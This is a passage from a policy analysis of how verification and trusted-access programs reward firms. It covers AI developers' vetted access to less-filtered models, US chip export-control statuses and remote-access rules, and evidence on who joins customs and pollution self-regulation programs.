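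An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says Anthropic may refuse an organization if it can't confirm what the organization does, or if it worries that someone could pass on the capabilities or that a government could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form, warns that OpenAI does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

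### How much demand the programs have

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that thousands of people in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak by September 3, 2026, about seven months after the program opened. CTPAT took about three years to certify roughly 4,000 members. The comparison is loose because an organization can have more than one workspace, and approving an online account is easier than reviewing a supply chain. OpenAI's count also leaves out how many applied or would have qualified.

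Anthropic's closest equivalent is Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early use of its most capable security model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the project began with about 50 participants and added 150. Anthropic chose the participants, so their number reflects its caution more than demand.

Still, the programs attracted applicants, largely because of the burden that default filters place on unverified users. When Anthropic released its general model Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's filters triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. That average can hide a very uneven burden. If 3 percent of sessions involve security or biology work, and the filters interrupt 90 percent of those and 2 percent of all others, the overall rate is about 4.6 percent. In that case, a security tester would have a strong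 reason to verify, even though most users would have none.

Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, but only vetted users can get Mythos, which has fewer filters in sensitive areas. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. A researcher whose work resembles that benchmark would gain almost nothing from verification, and Anthropic would avoid the work of vetting them if they didn't apply.

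The reward for verification shrinks if the developer improves its filters. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company began with a very broad biology filter and later retrained it to let more harmless requests through. Biologists with harmless questions then had less reason to apply for special access. Those who still needed it were more likely to be doing work that could also help someone make a weapon, so checking their purpose became more important.

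Other companies' models can also shrink the advantage of joining a trusted program. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that Glasswing gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available. Once anyone can use a similar model, a defender loses little by staying outside the program.

Members can also lose the access they joined for. Mythos 5 became unavailable in June 2026 because of US export controls, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the company restored it to a set of US organizations after the government approved this on June 26. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from some individuals because of a fault in its own verification process, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of approval. A firm that expects a one in five chance of losing access halfway through a year should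 value a year's membership about 10 percent lower, and lower still to account for the cost of the interruption.

Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program that lets researchers apply for more advanced biology capabilities. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the company had enrolled the first participants in an access program developed with the US government. It was then too early to tell how many biologists would accept the checks.

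### Subsidized computing and public machines

Verification can also give customers access to free or cheap computing. Anthropic offers a plan to verified heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories, who can then add their researchers. Any researcher can separately apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access, first for water utilities, local governments, small banks and other organizations with little money for security, and wants them to use it within six months.

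Governments do the same with publicly funded computers. The US National Science Foundation's ACCESS program gives researchers time on academic supercomputers and asks for more evidence for larger awards. The smallest award requires a brief project description, and the largest requires a proposal of up to ten pages, which experts review. These checks cover the applicant's institution and the quality of the science, so they don't amount to KYC. A government could add ownership checks for large awards without a cloud provider's agreement, because it allocates the computer time itself.

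A big subsidy can make almost any check worthwhile. If the start-up could get its $1.1 million of chip time free, it would spend $6,000 on paperwork even for a 1 percent chance of success. Large numbers of applications to such programs are therefore weak evidence of whether a paying customer would fill in the same forms to get a quota three days sooner. Governments can also extend the idea only so far, because taxpayers cover the full cost of each reward.

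### Access to a model and access to chips

AI developers filter their models because they worry about misuse, and checking a customer's identity and purpose eases that worry. Cloud providers limit how many chips a customer can use mostly because they worry about unpaid bills or don't have enough machines. The same checks do little to protect a provider from a customer's bankruptcy and don't relieve a shortage. This is why OpenAI warns that buying its services doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, whereas a cloud provider will usually find chips for a customer that commits to spending enough.

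The developer can also see more than a cloud provider. It can read stored prompts and block a single request, so it may refuse when a verified security tester suddenly asks how to extort a hospital. A cloud provider normally sees chip-hours, and many customers chose it on the understanding that it wouldn't look at their work. Monitoring them as developers do would break the privacy promise that helps it sell computing.

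Cutting off a cloud customer may also achieve less than removing a firm from Anthropic's program. A removed firm can no longer use the restricted version of the model, but a start-up cut off after a month of training may already have copied its finished model elsewhere. Heim and colleagues count cutting off customers among a provider's main powers, but for training it works best before the job is done. A cloud program would therefore have to do more of its checking in advance, or release a large allocation in stages. For 512 chips over 30 days, the provider could approve ten days at a time and compare the start-up's use with its declared plan before each extension.

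Customers can also switch chip providers more easily than they can replace a particular model. If one provider asks for ownership documents, another may rent out the same type of chip without them. But a security tester who wants Mythos has to accept Anthropic's conditions or use a different model, which may be worse at the job.

A cloud provider could still copy the developers by reserving something valuable for verified customers, such as clusters of more than 500 connected chips, but it would lose sales. If unverified customers spent $50 million a year on such clusters and moved half of that spending to competitors rather than go through the checks, the provider would lose $25 million a year. It would be reluctant to act alone, and an agreement among the large providers to act together could raise antitrust problems. A government can impose the burden on all of them at once and then offer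 relief from it, as it can with export licenses.

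## Export license relief for pre-approved data centers

When the US government drops a license requirement for a data center, it gives up some control over where the chips go but loses no sales. It can ask for a lot of information in return.

Normally, a company that wants to sell restricted chips abroad applies to BIS for a license. It names the buyer, the chips and their use, and BIS consults other departments before deciding. A license exception lets qualifying exports skip this step. Validated end-user status has a similar effect, but officials first put the buyer through one long review, after which any exporter can ship to it without a license for each order.

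Suppose a data center company in Kazakhstan, where exporters need a license, takes four deliveries of chips a year. Each application costs $50,000 in staff and lawyers' time, and the wait leaves a finished hall empty for an average of 30 days, which costs $40,000 a day. Licensing then costs the company $1.25 million per delivery, or $5 million a year. If validated status instead requires $3 million a year of security work and reporting, the company saves $2 million a year, before counting what it spent to get validated.

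Pre-approved status is worth far more to a data center if BIS would otherwise have refused the export licenses. A data center in Germany would gain nothing, since exporters can already ship there without a license.

### The Data Center VEU

BIS already ran a validated end-user (VEU) program for companies in China and India when it created the Data Center VEU in October 2024. It said it wanted "quick and reliable" exports to trusted data centers (Federal Register, 2024). The new program covered every country where exporters needed a license for advanced chips, except those under a US arms embargo.

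Either the data center or one of its suppliers could apply. The Kazakh company would have had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or something equally exceptional prevented it, and explain any dealings with organizations on US sanctions and export blacklists. The rest of the file would have covered security: who could enter the building, how the company screened staff, how it managed cloud customers' accounts, which vendors it used, and what it would do after a break-in. One document would have had to state how much computing power each type of use required, which officials could have compared with the company's later reports.

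The company could not qualify on its own. Its national government had to assure the US Commerce and State Departments that the technology would be used safely and securely. Officials would also consider the country's own export controls. A data center had little chance if its government wouldn't cooperate, however good its security was. Our furniture importer, by contrast, did not need a promise from Vietnam's government to join CTPAT.

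A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed the application. If the committee approved it, BIS sent a letter listing what the company could receive and on what conditions. The company might have to keep out people working for countries of concern, accept inspections by US officials, or limit how much computing power it sold to certain customers. Twice a year it had to report its stock of chips, how it was using them, who its customers were, and what they did with the machines. This resembles validation in CTPAT, except that the committee could visit before approval and the company had to report every six months.

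In return, exporters could ship the data center nearly everything it needed without individual licenses, including chips and other restricted equipment but not military items. The authorization covered only specific sites in a specific country, so a company that opened a second data center in another country needed approval for that one too. The company couldn't pass the chips on to anyone else.

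BIS estimated the paperwork at 29.4 minutes per submission, an average it already used for its licensing forms. That figure can't include the time it takes to write a cybersecurity plan or persuade a government to give assurances. But BIS lowered the risk of applying, because a failed application created no new license requirement and the company remained eligible for ordinary licenses.

BIS forecast ten applications when it estimated the rule's paperwork, but this doesn't show how many companies applied. The export regulations would list successful applicants by name. The small forecast was reasonable, since the scheme could appeal only to data centers that needed restricted chips, were in countries with cooperative governments and bought often enough to recover the cost of joining.

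### Larger allocations under the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration made validated status much more valuable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and added several ways to avoid it. A data center in a country where advanced chips had not previously required a license might now want to be validated.

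Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes two types of status. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States or one of 18 allied countries could apply for universal status, which covered sites in many countries. Companies from elsewhere, except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, could apply for national status, which limited total computing power.

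Most countries outside the allied group would each have had a cap equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip with a TPP of about 16,000, from 2025 through 2027. An agreement with the United States could have doubled that cap. A company with national status could have installed the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027. That is 64 times the 5,000 each company would have received if ten ordinary companies had split a country's 50,000 equally.

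Holders of universal status instead faced limits on where they could place their computing power. They could put no more than a quarter of it outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group. US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with two million H100s could place up to 140,000 in one such country outside the group, almost three times the shared cap.

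Small buyers had little reason to apply for validation. The rule's low-volume exception let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. That is about 1,700 H100s. A data center that bought 1,500 a year would have gained nothing from validation, but one that wanted 10,000 might have had no other way to get them.

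No data center ever received these rewards. Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In its November 2026 rule, BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the earlier rule.

Without the worldwide license requirement, exports to most countries again needed no license, so data centers there had no use for validated status. Exporters still needed licenses for about 40 countries, but it was unclear which parts of the old system still applied there. That uncertainty lasted until the November rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company preparing an application in the summer of 2025 could not have known which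 version of the status it was applying for.

### Whether the reward will last

A reward is reliable if a firm that keeps its side of the bargain can expect to still have the reward when it needs it. Reliability matters most when firms pay most of the cost before they see any benefit, as data centers do when they build secure facilities. If there is the same chance each year that the government will end the status, and we ignore interest, then

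expected gain = yearly saving ÷ yearly chance of losing the status − cost of getting validated

The Kazakh company saves $2 million a year after its running costs. If it spends $6 million on new security and lawyers to get validated, and the chance of losing the status is 10 percent a year, it can expect to keep the status for ten years and come out $14 million ahead. If the chance is 50 percent, it can expect to keep the status for only two years and lose $2 million overall. The participation condition therefore depends on how long a firm believes the reward will last, as well as how large it is.

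Validated status can end quickly. Samsung and SK hynix, two South Korean memory-chip makers, held the older type of status for their plants in China, so suppliers could send those plants US chipmaking equipment without individual licenses. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the status on December 31. It did not accuse either company of breaking the conditions. BIS called the arrangement a loophole that put US companies at a disadvantage, and said it would license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not to expand or upgrade.

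BIS expected the change to bring in about 1,000 additional license applications a year. Shortly before the deadline, the US government reportedly gave both companies annual licenses for 2026 instead. This kept much of the relief, since one yearly approval is far less work than hundreds of separate ones. But chipmakers plan plants over many years, and neither company could count on a license for 2027. The annual licenses also gave the government a chance to renegotiate every year.

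The withdrawal also matters because the threat of expulsion, which is supposed to keep members honest, is weaker when the program itself might end. Suppose a status is worth $10 million to a data center, which has a 5 percent chance of losing it this year if it is careful and a 40 percent chance if it is careless. Being careful is then worth 35 percent of $10 million, or $3.5 million. If there is also a separate 30 percent chance that the government ends the program for everyone, the careful firm has a 66.5 percent chance of keeping its status and the careless one has a 42 percent chance, so being careful is worth only $2.45 million.

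The Data Center VEU lasted just over two years. Holland & Knight reported that the November 2026 rule removed it along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule's system. If the Kazakh company had won approval on the first day, it would have saved about $4.3 million by the time the program ended, less than the $6 million it spent. It would still have had the security, and its customer records would help it under the new rule.

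BIS could create and end the status easily because it did both through regulations that took effect on publication, without a public comment period beforehand. CBP couldn't abolish CTPAT by publishing a notice, because Congress wrote that program into law.

### Rules that change for the past

Governments can also make disclosure riskier by changing how they interpret old rules. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared they could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore.

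BIS now considers some of this renting to have been illegal since October 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a rule from that month covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China, but did not state whether this included chips located in another country and used remotely by a Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now applies the phrase where a Chinese company was the sole or main remote user, with more than half of a data center's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

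Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. A court might therefore find that BIS lacks the power to impose parts of the new rule.

Applicants to voluntary programs hand over information that could be used against them. A data center that applied for the Data Center VEU in 2024 had to list its customers. If it rented most of its chips to a Chinese company, believing from earlier guidance that this was legal, its application could later help BIS build a case against it. To encourage firms to volunteer such records, a government could promise not to use them to punish conduct that its guidance allowed at the time.

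### What the November 2026 rule rewards

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip export limits. The rule doesn't create a new version of the Data Center VEU, but it still treats some firms more lightly than others, often because of where they are based.

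Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. They don't need one if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. According to WilmerHale, suppliers using this exemption must send BIS detailed product information every month. These reports are more frequent than those under the Data Center VEU, which were due twice a year, but they come from the supplier and seem to concern the goods rather than the data center's customers.

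An American cloud company in Malaysia gets this relief without submitting a security plan, while a Malaysian competitor can't earn it by having better security. BIS may still find nationality a useful signal, since it can more easily investigate and penalize a company based in the United States. But the exemption gives the Malaysian company no reason to improve its checks, and might instead give it a reason to sell itself to an American parent.

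**Approved chip designers.** Many companies design chips and pay a factory, called a foundry, to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that foundries often can't tell how powerful a finished chip will be, because a designer can misstate its performance or have another company package it into a more powerful product. BIS therefore told foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips, unless they can overcome the presumption in one of several ways.

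Under the November rule, foundries and packaging companies need a license to ship restricted AI chips anywhere in the world if the chip's designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". To become approved, a designer applies to BIS, and the same committee that reviewed data centers decides whether to add it to a public list. Other designers can count as authorized if they meet set criteria.

Holland & Knight notes that designers based outside Taiwan and certain groups of favored countries can't be authorized, which excludes those in Israel. Israeli designers that already have approved status can carry on, but those without it face immediate disruption. Approved status is unusual as a reward because it survived a change in the rules and may have become more valuable as a result.

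In a July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS gave the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and approved companies license-free access to advanced chips. Exporters still need a license to send these chips to anyone else in the country. State-owned corporations don't count as part of the government. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the companies approved at the time: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries, and two UAE companies, G42 and Core42.

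G42 and Core42 received approval for only 270 days, which will end on April 6, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" or go through BIS's application process. Because the two companies know when their approval ends, they can avoid placing orders that would arrive after it expires. Samsung and SK hynix had no end date to plan around until BIS announced one four months ahead.

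Other private companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them. BIS considers US security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's compliance record and ability to follow the rules. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process undefined, whereas applicants for the Data Center VEU knew which documents to prepare. A UAE company that can't tell whether BIS wants a ten-page letter or a new security system can't estimate what joining will cost. BIS promises to notify an applicant within five days of reaching a decision, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, but that doesn't limit how long the decision takes.

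The November rule kept this arrangement. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the recipient and every end user must be on the list, so a single unlisted end user brings back the license requirement. BIS reviews license applications for unlisted companies with a presumption of approval, so they can probably still get chips. The list therefore mainly reduces delay and uncertainty. Listed companies must still follow the new controls on renting computing power to Chinese firms.

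BIS has also made KYC checks a condition for getting a license. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, exporters can get easier license reviews for some chips sold to China, including Nvidia's H200. The buyer must run rigorous checks to keep out unauthorized remote users, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half of shipments to US customers. This is a weaker reward than an exemption because a Chinese buyer with good checks could still be refused, but demand might well exceed supply under the sales cap.

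| Status | How a firm gets it | Benefit | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center VEU | Security and customer disclosures, plus government assurances | Chips and other equipment for approved sites without individual licenses | Removed |
| National status under the AI Diffusion Rule | Vetting by BIS | Its own large chip allocation | Removed, never enforced |
| US headquarters in one of the five countries | Having a US headquarters or ultimate parent | Chips without the new country license, with monthly reports by the supplier | In force |
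| Approved chip designer | Application to BIS | Makers can ship its chips without the license that unapproved designers' chips need | In force |
| UAE approved list | Named by BIS or approved on application | Chips without a license if all end users are listed | In force, with two approvals due to end in April 2027 |

### Burdens on data centers and their suppliers

The other half of the November rule, the license requirement tied to a data center's customers, applies everywhere, including in countries where chips otherwise need no license. It takes effect when a data center rents more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s.

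At 16,000 TPP per chip, a cluster of 512 H100s totals about 8.2 million TPP. A data center could rent that much to one Chinese-owned start-up without triggering the requirement, but renting the same amount to a second would bring the total to 16.4 million and trigger it. The limit applies to all such customers together, so a data center can't judge one customer's request without knowing who else it is serving. Splitting the customers between two sites doesn't avoid the requirement if the sites share work over a network and operate as one.

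WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a license. The comparison is inexact because the older threshold limited the chips that one buyer could receive in a year, while the new one limits the computing power that a data center rents to companies from certain countries. A data center with 100,000 chips and no such customers is well below the new threshold.

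The data center must still prove this to its suppliers, which need records of its KYC checks. Holland & Knight adds that the requirement can apply when a permitted customer trains AI models for a Chinese company. The customer's registration papers might not reveal that, so the data center may have to ask what the customer is doing and for whom.

When a data center can't or won't share enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows its chips are going to a prohibited use, so it needs a license, according to Holland & Knight, WilmerHale and Legal 500. National Law Review treats a refusal as only a red flag, in which case the exporter might be able to clear up the doubt with other evidence, such as company registers. Under either reading, the exporter can't ship the chips straight away.

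Suppose a supplier sells to ten data centers, and only one of them rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. If there were no penalty for silence, some of the other nine might keep their customer lists private, and the tenth could hide among them. With the presumption, each of the nine does better by answering, so the supplier can soon identify the tenth by its silence. The threat of losing chips could produce more disclosure than the Data Center VEU did by offering relief to a few applicants. But the tenth could still submit a false list, and the supplier has no power to inspect its logs.

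The presumption may also be hard on honest data centers, because privacy law might prevent one from naming its customers, and the rule treats a data center that cannot answer like one that refuses. The Data Center VEU excused a company from listing its customers if the law prohibited it from doing so. An outside certifier could help here too, if BIS accepted its certificates.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS will decide applications case by case. According to Legal 500, the rule doesn't settle what happens to a data center that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline. US companies are not exempt from this part of the rule, so an American cloud provider in Singapore could receive its chips without a license and still need one to keep a large Chinese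 customer.

Companies that report the arrangement to BIS can avoid the data center requirement for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The systems must do nothing else, so a shopping site that used the same chips to write product descriptions with a generative model would lose the exemption. A data center relying on the exemption would therefore have to know what its customer was running as well as who the customer was.

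BIS can add more countries to the five, and has warned that it may act against countries that tolerate evasion. This makes it harder for data center operators in countries such as Vietnam or India to predict their baseline burden in 2028. That uncertainty makes a lasting exemption more attractive, if BIS ever offers one that companies in those countries can earn.

### The proposed exemption for cloud providers

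The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal on identifying foreign customers came closer than any other rule to rewarding cloud providers for policing themselves, but it never took effect. It was meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. Providers would have had to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, contact information and IP addresses, verify each customer's identity, and certify their programs to the department every year. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

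A provider could ask for an exemption from the identification requirements if it ran a program to deter abuse of its services. The program would have to look for signs of malicious use and respond to them. Commerce would judge whether the program was good enough and could withdraw the exemption later.

Large providers would probably have gained most from the exemption. If identifying a foreign customer costs $5 a year and a good deterrence program costs $600,000, a provider with 200,000 foreign customers would spend $1 million on identification, so the exemption would save it $400,000. A provider with 10,000 would spend only $50,000 on identification, so identifying them all would be cheaper than running the program. Large providers also tend to have abuse teams already, which would lower the extra cost of qualifying.

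The exemption had a drawback for pre-verification, because an exempt provider would have less reason to learn who owned its customers. Watching behavior is a sensible way to catch a hacker who is attacking other computers, but it does much less to reveal that a customer belongs to a company in an arms-embargoed country. A front company that quietly rented chips and trained a model might show none of the signs of abuse.

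Commerce does not appear to have finalized the 2024 proposal, which rested on two executive orders, one from January 2021 on malicious cyber activity and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked the second in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the AI training reports but not for the identification program. The November 2026 rule partly overlaps with the proposal, but its license requirement concerns chips sent to foreign countries, so it does not cover foreign customers who rent chips inside the United States. The proposal would have required those customers to identify themselves unless their provider was exempt.

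## Why risky firms stay out

Most of the rewards described so far require a firm to let someone examine it. An honest importer may find this tedious, but it could ruin a company that smuggles cocaine in furniture or a front company that rents chips for a blacklisted laboratory. A program's rewards and burdens therefore determine which kinds of firm join as well as how many, which economists call selection. A program can attract thousands of careful firms and still miss the few that the agency most wanted to find.

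### How a risky firm decides

An honest firm compares the reward with the cost of joining. A risky firm also has to consider that the checks might reveal what it is doing. It stays out if

reward < vetting cost + chance of being caught × loss if caught

Suppose a program offers a reward of $40,000 a year and vetting costs a firm $30,000. An honest firm gains $10,000 by joining. A smuggler of the same size faces a 10 percent chance that vetting exposes it, which would cost it $500,000 in goods, fines and lost contracts. This adds an expected loss of $50,000, so joining would leave the smuggler $40,000 worse off on average.

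At any reward between $30,000 and $80,000, the honest firm would join and the smuggler would stay out. Above $80,000 the smuggler would join too, so an agency that keeps raising its reward to attract more honest firms will eventually attract smugglers. Better vetting lets the agency offer more before that happens. The smuggler would break even at $130,000 if the chance of being caught were 20 percent, but at $40,000 if it were only 2 percent.

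The chance in the formula is the increase that comes from joining, since inspectors can also catch smugglers outside the program. If a smuggler has a 4 percent chance of being caught outside and a 10 percent chance inside, joining adds six points, or $30,000 in expected losses. If the chance is 10 percent either way, joining is no riskier for the smuggler than for an honest firm.

Lighter treatment may also be worth more to a smuggler, because inspectors would seize fewer of its illegal loads. If fewer seizures added $60,000 to the $40,000 reward in the original example, the smuggler would join.

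Vetting mistakes hurt the agency by discouraging honest firms from applying. If the agency wrongly accuses one honest applicant in 100, and the accusation costs that firm $500,000, an honest firm's expected gain from applying falls from $10,000 to $5,000. At two in 100 the gain disappears, and honest firms stay out along with the smugglers.

### Staying out, reforming or exploiting the program

Many risky firms aren't criminal, but smugglers take advantage of their broken locks or unvetted drivers. Such a firm can stay out of the program, join and fix its problems, or join, fix nothing and still get the lighter treatment.

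In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox describe two ways the last outcome comes about. In adverse selection, bad performers join to hide how bad they are. In moral hazard, firms adopt a standard in form but avoid the effort it requires.

Suppose the careless firm could fix its security for $15,000 a year and would then have nothing to fear from vetting. Without the fix, it stands to lose the same $500,000 as the smuggler. Vetting still costs $30,000.

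| Reward | Chance that vetting catches an unreformed firm | Gain if it joins and reforms | Gain if it joins and changes nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 10% | −$5,000 | −$40,000 | Stay out |
| $50,000 | 10% | $5,000 | −$30,000 | Join and reform |
| $50,000 | 2% | $5,000 | $10,000 | Join and change nothing |

A larger reward leads the careless firm to improve its security and join, but only if the vetting is good. If the vetting is weak, the same reward leads the firm to join while hiding its poor security. The agency would then be worse off than with no program, because it would inspect the firm less often and get no better security in return.

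### What the customs data can't show

GAO's January 2026 audit gives the best available figures on security incidents among CTPAT members. It linked 480 members, about 4 percent of the membership, to roughly 2,200 incidents in fiscal years 2020 through 2024. Those were about 1 percent of the 215,000 incidents that CBP recorded in the cargo supply chain over that period. Members bring in about half of US imports by value, so the 1 percent share makes the program look very successful.

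Much of the contrast comes from what CBP counted. Express carriers, which deliver parcels door to door, were involved in 81 percent of all incidents. If none of the members' incidents involved express carriers, members would account for a little over 5 percent of the rest. The import figure is also in dollars, while a parcel of counterfeit watches and a container of cocaine each count as one incident.

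CBP also inspects members less, so it has fewer chances to catch them. Suppose members and non-members each send 100,000 shipments, and one in 1,000 contains contraband in both groups. If CBP randomly inspects 2 percent of members' shipments and 6 percent of non-members', it will find about two illegal shipments among members and six among non-members. Members would look three times as clean in CBP's records, even though both groups ship contraband at the same rate.

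The list of members' incidents has gaps too. CBP's headquarters staff leave out incidents that field offices identify or members report themselves, and about 39 percent of entries don't describe what officers seized. But the total also includes some double counting.

Which members appear on the list reflects their type of business more than their honesty. Air and sea carriers, which carry other people's goods, make up less than 1 percent of the membership but account for about 60 percent of members' recorded involvement. Only 49 importers appear, about 1.5 percent of those in the program. Two-thirds of the 480 listed members had a single incident in five years, and such a member could be a smuggler, a careless firm or a careful one that was unlucky.

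None of these figures shows how many risky firms stayed out. The roughly 213,000 incidents without a member could come from 500 firms with 426 incidents each or from 100,000 firms with about two each. Many probably involve private individuals who ordered pills by mail and could never have joined CTPAT. The figures also leave out smugglers that CBP never caught and firms that considered applying but were put off by the site visit.

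CBP could learn more by inspecting random samples of members' and non-members' shipments at the same rate. If 0.1 percent of members' shipments and 0.3 percent of non-members' contained contraband, CBP would find about 10 cases among members and 30 among non-members in 10,000 inspections of each group, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It could also compare each member's incidents before and after joining. This would help separate firms that reformed from firms that were always careful, but it would miss firms that never applied.

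### What happened in pollution and safety programs

Researchers know far more about who joins voluntary pollution programs than about who joins customs programs. Since 1987, large US factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they belong to a program. Researchers can therefore compare members and non-members on the same measure, whereas customs has never had a measure that covers both groups.

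The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, when public opinion of the industry was poor after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices. They graded their own progress once a year, and nobody outside the company had to check the grades. By the time King and Lenox studied the program, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

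King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. So were larger firms and firms with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

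Members also improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between firms and facilities, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That adjustment depends on the few firms that joined or left during the study, so it is weak evidence. More cautious members might also have reported their releases more fully, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox put more weight on finding no sign that the program had sped up its members' progress.

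In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 and accounted for the fact that firms choose whether to join. Part of their method relies on firms joining as a whole. If local politics push Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to end up in the program too. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly change the Louisiana plant's releases, so any change there is more likely to be due to the program.

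Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would have offset nearly four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found increases of 7 to 9 percent in pollution per employee, and only in some of its calculations. Neither version found that members polluted less on average.

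The association has since introduced outside certification. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 percent since 2017. These are the association's own figures and cover only its members, so they don't show whether the audits caused the decline.

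Under its 33/50 program, the EPA asked companies in 1991 to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that the EPA invited 10,167 firms and 1,294 accepted. The firms that joined, about 13 percent of those invited, produced 58.8 percent of the releases in 1990. Between 1990 and 1996, members cut their releases by 59.3 percent and non-members by 42.9 percent.

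Those totals may overstate the program's effect, because members might have cut their releases anyway. Innes and Sam studied 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995 and found evidence that joining led to lighter regulatory scrutiny, that firms joined partly because they expected this, and that pollution fell. Firms seem to have expected and received lighter scrutiny even though the EPA had officially promised members no relief from normal enforcement.

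Sam, Innes and Khanna found one way joining may have changed firms. Members were encouraged to adopt a system for managing environmental quality throughout the business, and firms that adopted it released less of the 17 chemicals. This is the clearest evidence here that some firms reform after joining.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, reached a less encouraging result from a narrower comparison of 2,034 facilities whose 197 parent companies had all joined. Some facilities had made their own commitments to the EPA, while others had left that to their parent company. Facilities with larger releases were more likely to commit, but committing was not associated with a fall in releases. The comparison could hide a real effect, because a parent company that had promised cuts might also have made them at facilities that had not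 committed themselves.

Bi and Khanna (2012) also examined the program facility by facility, for 1988 to 1995. According to Vidovic and Khanna, a 2009 version of that work included facilities whose parent companies had never joined and found a significant fall in releases at participating facilities. The program's estimated effect seems to depend heavily on the comparison group.

| Study | Program and sample | Effect on members' pollution |
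|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Responsible Care, 3,606 facilities | No faster improvement, possibly slower |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Responsible Care, 3,278 plants | 15.9% higher |
| Innes and Sam | 33/50, 319 firms | Lower |
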